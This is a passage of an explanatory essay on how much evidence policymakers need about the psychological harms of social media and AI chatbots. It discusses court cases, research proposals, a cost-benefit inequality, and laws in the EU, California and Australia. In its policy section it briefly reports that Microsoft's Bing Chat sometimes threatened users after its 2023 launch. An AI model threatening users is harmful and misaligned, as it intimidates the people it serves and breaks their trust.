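Even a real effect may explain little of a trend. Suppose 30% of teenagers use chatbots heavily and this raises their risk of an eating disorder by half. The overall rate would rise by 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. If diagnoses had meanwhile risen by 50%, chatbots would account for less than a third of the increase. Twenge's testimony relied partly on the claim that no other cause fits the rise in teenage depression as well as social media. A good fit in time is worth investigating, but many things changed in the same years. A 2024 report by the US National Academies found that the research didn't support a population-level effect of social media.

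### Can anyone meet these standards in time?

A serious objection is that researchers will never meet such standards for products that change every few months. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a London 14-year-old who died in 2017. A coroner attributed her death partly to "the negative effects of online content" while scientists were still debating whether such content does harm. According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, the paper describes a "failing cycle" in which companies put too little money into safety research and withhold data, so independent scientists can't produce causal evidence quickly. Governments then lack grounds to act, and the companies have no reason to do more.

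They propose several changes:

- Registries would let the public report harms, as drivers and officials report car crashes, and existing records such as death registers would note whether technology was involved.
- Researchers would test safer designs while they were still gathering evidence of harm, instead of waiting for proof.
- A system of "minimum viable evidence" would set how much evidence is enough to start those tests. Panels of the public or of experts could choose the threshold, and it would drop for a company that obstructed independent research.
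- An independent body would rank products by their potential for harm, as chemists already do with chemicals, to reward safer alternatives.

Matias has since argued, in Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, for involving the public in research as an early warning system. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) that reviewers lean too heavily on randomised trials, which often find small or conflicting effects. Trials can miss effects that spread between people, such as the effect friends' televisions may have had in Fiji.

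Weaker standards have misled people before. In 1954, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* that comic books led children into delinquency, relying largely on children he had seen in his clinics. The US Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a strict code. Nearly 60 years later, the comics scholar Carol Tilley compared the book with his case notes and found that he had altered and combined the children's stories. Early estimates of the effects of violent video games also shrank as methods improved. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, fear that studies of AI and young people will repeat the shortcomings of the social media research, and urge researchers to fix them first.

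A lower standard of evidence misses fewer real harms but accepts more false ones. Suppose 20 of 100 suspected harms are real. A loose standard that accepts 90% of the real harms and 30% of the others would accept 42, of which 24 are false, and miss two real harms. A strict standard that accepts 60% of the real harms and 5% of the others would accept 16, of which four are false, and miss eight real harms.

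The objection that research is too slow is strongest for claims about disorders and trends, which take years to test. It is much weaker for claims about momentary and lasting effects. Ibrahim and colleagues ran and reported their trial of affirming chatbots within a year, and an online experiment with generated pictures takes days. Researchers can also test properties such as warmth or agreeableness, which outlast any single model. Companies already compare versions of their products on large numbers of users, so much of the delay comes from their control of the data.

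Much of the disagreement also disappears once the threshold for testing a remedy is separated from the threshold for saying that something caused harm. "Minimum viable evidence" concerns the first. Forty reports of delusions among an unknown number of users of a new companion app would be a good reason to randomise some users to a version that challenges strange beliefs, but would not justify a headline saying that the app causes psychosis.

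## Whether policy should wait for the evidence

Making a remedy compulsory goes further than testing it, because the rules also bind people who never volunteered for a trial. Australia requires social media companies to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, California regulates companion chatbots, and the European Union requires companies to disclose AI-generated content. If the aim is to prevent psychological harm, none of these governments had evidence that meets the standard in the table above for a lasting effect, let alone for a disorder or a population trend.

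### The case for waiting

Governments and campaigners have often raised alarms about new media on weak evidence. In the US Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), Justice Antonin Scalia recounted more than a century of such alarms, in which critics blamed juvenile delinquency on cheap crime novels, then on films, radio dramas, comic books, television and song lyrics. In 1915 the Court allowed broad censorship of films, and did not reverse course until 1952. After Fredric Wertham's campaign against comics, New York's legislature passed a ban on selling some of them to minors, but the governor vetoed it as unconstitutional.

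The California law in *Brown* banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with a fine of up to $1,000. The majority held that games are speech. A law that restricts speech because of its content has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to identify an actual problem and show that the restriction is necessary to solve it. California admitted it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors, and asked the Court to accept the legislature's prediction that such a link existed. Scalia answered that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because the state bore the risk of uncertainty.

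Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, complained that nearly all the research was correlational. This was unfair to the laboratory studies, in which psychologists had randomly assigned participants to games. His criticism of what those studies measured was stronger. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Craig Anderson, the psychologist whose work California relied on most, had testified in a similar case that the effects of violent games were about as large as those of violent television. He had also acknowledged the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and from a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these, so the majority doubted that preventing aggression was its real purpose. Davis Wright Tremaine (2011), a law firm, called this part of the case a failure of proof.

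The comparison with cartoons applies closely to generated pictures. In the Pepperdine experiment, generated and human influencers lowered women's body satisfaction by similar amounts. An American law that restricted only generated influencers would leave most of the supposed harm in place, and a court would probably ask why the law singled them out.

Seven of the nine justices voted against the law, but Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, rejected Scalia's reasoning. Alito thought the law was too imprecise. He also warned against assuming that a new technology is the same as an older one, and against dismissing legislators' judgement about it. Scalia replied that if Alito was unsure whether games differed from other media in a way that mattered, the state had not met its burden.

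People who oppose early regulation of AI make similar arguments, usually about dangers other than psychological harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote several of these opponents, and disagree with them, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on advanced AI and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, an investor, wants governments to wait until they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

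Restrictions also have drawbacks that their supporters tend not to mention. To keep children off a service, a company has to check everyone's age, and so collect more personal data from adults too. A rule that made chatbots colder might protect a few people from delusions but take away a small comfort from many others.

### The case against waiting

Waiting makes sense only if the evidence will eventually arrive, and companies control much of it. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened users after its launch in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Companies also have a reason not to put possible dangers in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about one can later sway a jury. If governments refuse to regulate without evidence, companies have a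 further reason not to collect it.

People who oppose waiting argue that evidence accumulates fastest on the effects that are easiest to measure. Research on body image fits this pattern, with dozens of experiments on momentary ratings and very few on effects a year later. A government that acted only on the best-supported claim would regulate the mildest harm first.

A record without accidents may also show little. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The formula behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 28% on the failure rate after nine flights without a failure, so those missions offered very little reassurance.

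Casper and colleagues' main historical example is tobacco. In 1965 a doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who had helped British American Tobacco delay regulation as its head of research, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The example is a good one, but it was chosen with hindsight. People who demanded more evidence about comic books were right, and nobody knows at first whether a new product will turn out more like cigarettes or comics.

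Casper and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what companies may do with their systems, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process regulation limits how they do it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that weak science can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason to introduce process rules sooner. Their 15 proposals are all process rules, including independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They answer the objection that this information could lead to stricter rules later by arguing that it would do so only by persuading policymakers.

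Governments are the main defenders of restricting products now. Their best argument is that many of today's children will have grown up before a ten-year study is finished. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites research commissioned by the Australian government before its age limit began. The research found that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, about 70% of them had seen harmful content and more than half had experienced cyberbullying. These figures justify concern about what children encounter online, but they don't show how much better off the children would be without an account.

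### Rules that produce evidence

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. They make no policy recommendations, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that improve the information available for later decisions.

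In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a related position. They wanted strong evidence before governments made commitments that are hard to undo, but they also called for incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues found the proposals too vague, and objected that five of the 17 had not listed their ties to companies that regulation might affect. The two groups' positions are close, though, since both want more information from developers and neither thinks that weak evidence justifies sweeping restrictions.

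For psychological harm, such rules could take several forms:

- **Data access.** Companies would have to let independent researchers link chat logs to health records, with users' consent.
- **Staged release.** A company launching a companion feature would open it first in a randomly chosen half of cities. The random order would avoid the doubts that Eckles raised about Facebook's early expansion.
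- **Trials of safeguards.** A regulator would let a company choose between two designs for a warning, provided that it tested both on randomly chosen users and published the results.

Privacy is the most serious drawback of data access, because conversations with an AI companion can be more intimate than medical records. Some people also dislike experimenting on users without asking them. But companies already do this when they compare versions of their products, so the rules would mainly require them to publish the results. A requirement to study a harm can also delay action indefinitely unless the rule sets a date for a decision.

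### Wrongs that need no effect size

People use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. Bengio and colleagues describe this misuse as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. A similar gap would be a reason for caution about restricting pictures of thin women, where the concern is the effect on viewers. It matters much less here because the wrong is done to the person in the picture. Using her likeness sexually without her permission wrongs her even if no viewer is affected and even if she never finds out. Similarly, prosecutors don't need a standardised effect size to charge a man who hides a camera in a changing room.

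The European Union has adopted this approach. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, reports that recent amendments to the EU's AI Act explicitly prohibit AI systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026. Research can still help with enforcement, for example by showing which tools people misuse and whether the ban reduces the number of victims, but the case for the ban doesn't depend on those findings.

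The argument needs limits, since people could call anything they dislike an inherent wrong. Scalia wrote in *Brown* that "disgust is not a valid basis for restricting expression". A sensible test is whether an identifiable person's consent is missing. A generated influencer resembles nobody in particular, and people who slim their own selfies choose to, so harm from either has to be shown with evidence. A chatbot that claims to be human is closer to the sexual images, because the user agreed to talk to a person, not a program. That is a reason to require disclosure even if disclosure doesn't affect anyone's mood.

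### A rule for deciding

Where the case for a measure does depend on its effects, a simple inequality shows which evidence matters. A government should act when

p × e × L > C

- p is the probability that the content really causes the harm
- e is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent
- L is the loss if the harm is real and nobody acts
- C is the cost of the measure, including lost speech, privacy and useful services

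Suppose L is 100 and C is 5. The measure is then worthwhile when p × e is above 0.05, which gives these thresholds:

| Share of harm prevented (e) | Act when the probability of harm (p) is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | never |

If a remedy costs a twentieth as much as the harm would, it can be worth adopting even when the harm is probably not real, provided it would prevent half of that harm. It is never worth adopting if it would prevent only a twentieth, because the benefit would only equal the cost even if the harm were certain.

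Evidence that a remedy works can matter more than evidence of harm. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a harm of 100 units is real, and a remedy would prevent 5% of it. The expected benefit is 2 units. Proving the harm is real would raise the benefit to 5, which still doesn't exceed the remedy's cost. Finding a remedy that prevents half the harm would raise the expected benefit to 20. Most research in this field, however, is about whether the harm exists.

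The calculation also explains some of the disagreement. People who want to wait believe p is low or C is higher than lawmakers admit. Casper and colleagues believe published estimates of p are unreliable because companies hold the data. Evidence-generating rules are mostly a way to estimate e.

Reversibility can change the answer. Suppose p is 0.15, L and C are now yearly amounts, and e is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. The yearly benefit would be 7.5 or 0.75, which averages 4.1. That is less than the cost of 5, so a government choosing once for ten years should do nothing, since it would expect to lose about 9. Now suppose it can adopt the measure for one year, learn what e is, and repeal the measure if it doesn't work:

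- the trial year loses 0.9 on average
- half the time the measure works, and each of the other nine years gains 7.5 − 5 = 2.5
- the expected total is −0.9 + 0.5 × 9 × 2.5 = 10.4

A measure that otherwise wouldn't be worth trying becomes worth trying if someone evaluates it within the year and repeal is politically possible. The case for acting before the evidence comes in is also stronger when the harm is irreversible. A death can't be undone, so a risk to life justifies acting at a lower probability than a risk to mood.

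The inequality has limits. Nobody can measure C and L in the same units with any precision, and the people a measure burdens are often not the people it protects. American courts also won't use the inequality to decide which speech the law may restrict. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court repeated its earlier description of such balancing as "startling and dangerous".

### Disclosure laws

According to *Illegally beautiful*, France, Israel and Norway require a notice on digitally altered commercial pictures, and lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed similar rules. Few researchers have studied the effects of these notices. In the experiments described earlier, warnings on retouched photographs did not make women more satisfied with their bodies. If labels are supposed to work by changing how viewers feel, e is close to zero, and their low cost is not enough reason to require them.

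These laws might also work by changing the bodies viewers see, since an advertiser who doesn't want the notice may retouch less. Label experiments can't detect this effect because both groups see the same pictures. Researchers could look for it by comparing advertisements in Norway before and after its law with advertisements in neighbouring countries over the same period.

The EU's disclosure rules are broader. Since 2 August 2026 they have covered products that talk to users or generate images, audio, video or text, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. Companies don't have to label what their systems generated before that date, according to Reed Smith, another law firm. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add marks that software can read. The European Commission has also published a voluntary code on marking AI content, which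 Addleshaw Goddard (2026) summarises.

There is the same reason to doubt that these rules would protect body image as there is for the notices on retouched photographs. The rules have other justifications, such as honesty, and they could also make research easier. The trial proposed earlier, which would hide posts showing generated people from volunteers' feeds, needed about 6,300 people per group because software might catch only half of those posts. If the new marks raised that share to 90%, the trial would need about 1,900 per group. This assumes that platforms keep the marks when users upload pictures, and that creators don't remove them.

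### California's companion-chatbot law

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* describes it as a step beyond earlier rules that only required businesses to disclose that a chatbot was not human. Operators must have a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing suicidal content, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. After every three hours of continuous use, they must remind minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging minors into sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

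The crisis protocols are the easiest part of the law to justify. A helpline referral can help someone whose despair has nothing to do with the chatbot, so the state doesn't need to show that chatbots cause suicidal thoughts. In the inequality, p becomes the probability that some users are suicidal, which is 1. The loss is also very large. If the protocols cost a thousandth of the loss, referrals that prevent even 1% of it easily satisfy the inequality.

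Break reminders are harder to judge. Few users are likely to reach the three hours that trigger one. The 13-year-old girl who talked to her chatbot for five hours at night would have received one reminder if she never paused, and it is unknown whether it would have sent her to bed. An operator could easily test the effect of reminders by randomly assigning teenagers to receive them after one, two or three hours and comparing how long they went on talking.

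The law does require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The count will be hard to interpret by itself. If one company reports 5,000 referrals and another 500, the first may have more users, more distressed users, better detection or more false alarms. The count would be much more useful if companies also reported how many people used the service and what a sample of the referred users did next.

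Lawmakers are already considering changes in a 2026 follow-up bill, SB 1119. Some children's and privacy advocates wanted it to be stronger, while trade associations called it too prescriptive and a group representing startups objected to its cost. Neither side could cite a trial of the existing safeguards.

### Australia's age limit

Australia's age limit is the best evaluated of these laws. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, included no chatbot services in its original list of ten. Its report *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the limit began with their answers about three months later.

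The share of children with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Asked why they still had accounts, half of the children said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 37% had listed their age as 16 or over.

These figures put a rough bound on e. If the harm comes from using the platforms, and the children who stopped were typical users, the limit had prevented about 4.4 / 85.9 = 5% of it after three months. With the costs and losses assumed above, a measure that weak is never worthwhile. If the harm comes from holding an account, with its notifications and messages from strangers, the share prevented is 10.3 / 52.4 = 20%, and the limit is worthwhile if p is above 0.25. Neither figure accounts for children who kept using the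 platforms but used them less. The regulator found that boys reported using social media less often, while girls did not.

Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, but this is almost no evidence about whether social media harms them. Suppose losing an account improves a child's mood by 0.06 standard deviations, the effect of leaving Facebook in the large trial. If one child in ten lost an account, the average improvement would be 0.006 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 436,000 children in each of two groups to detect it. The effect could be larger if whole groups of friends leave together, and there are early signs that norms are changing, as the share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%.

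The limit may also have had unwanted effects. The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23% to 33%. Children used messaging apps and online games more often, and more of them used Pinterest and Reddit. But the regulator had no comparison group, and a summer holiday fell between the two surveys, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

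A separate study of 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 came to a similar conclusion about compliance. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, and that between 15% and 19% of adolescents had used a fake account. Daily use was stable among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The older group gives a partial comparison because the limit didn't apply to them. If use would otherwise have risen at every age, the limit did more than the before-and-after figures suggest. But the rise in the older group may partly reflect age, since teenagers tend to use social media more as they get older.

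Enforcement could raise e without any new evidence of harm. In March 2026 the regulator said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Platforms that systematically fail to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

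Evaluation of the law will continue while it is enforced. The regulator plans to survey children again up to two years after the limit began, and an independent review of the law is due within the same period. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to measure adolescents' mental health in four waves, treating the law as a natural experiment. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, the same team notes that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health, and that many adolescents consider social media critical to their social lives.

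France, Spain, Greece, Norway, Britain and Türkiye have moved towards limits similar to Australia's. If they copy Australia before its results are known, they may adopt a measure that barely reduces use. If they start at different times, though, researchers could compare countries that have begun with those still waiting, as they compared colleges with and without Facebook. That would work only if all the countries start surveying children with the same questions before the first new law takes effect.
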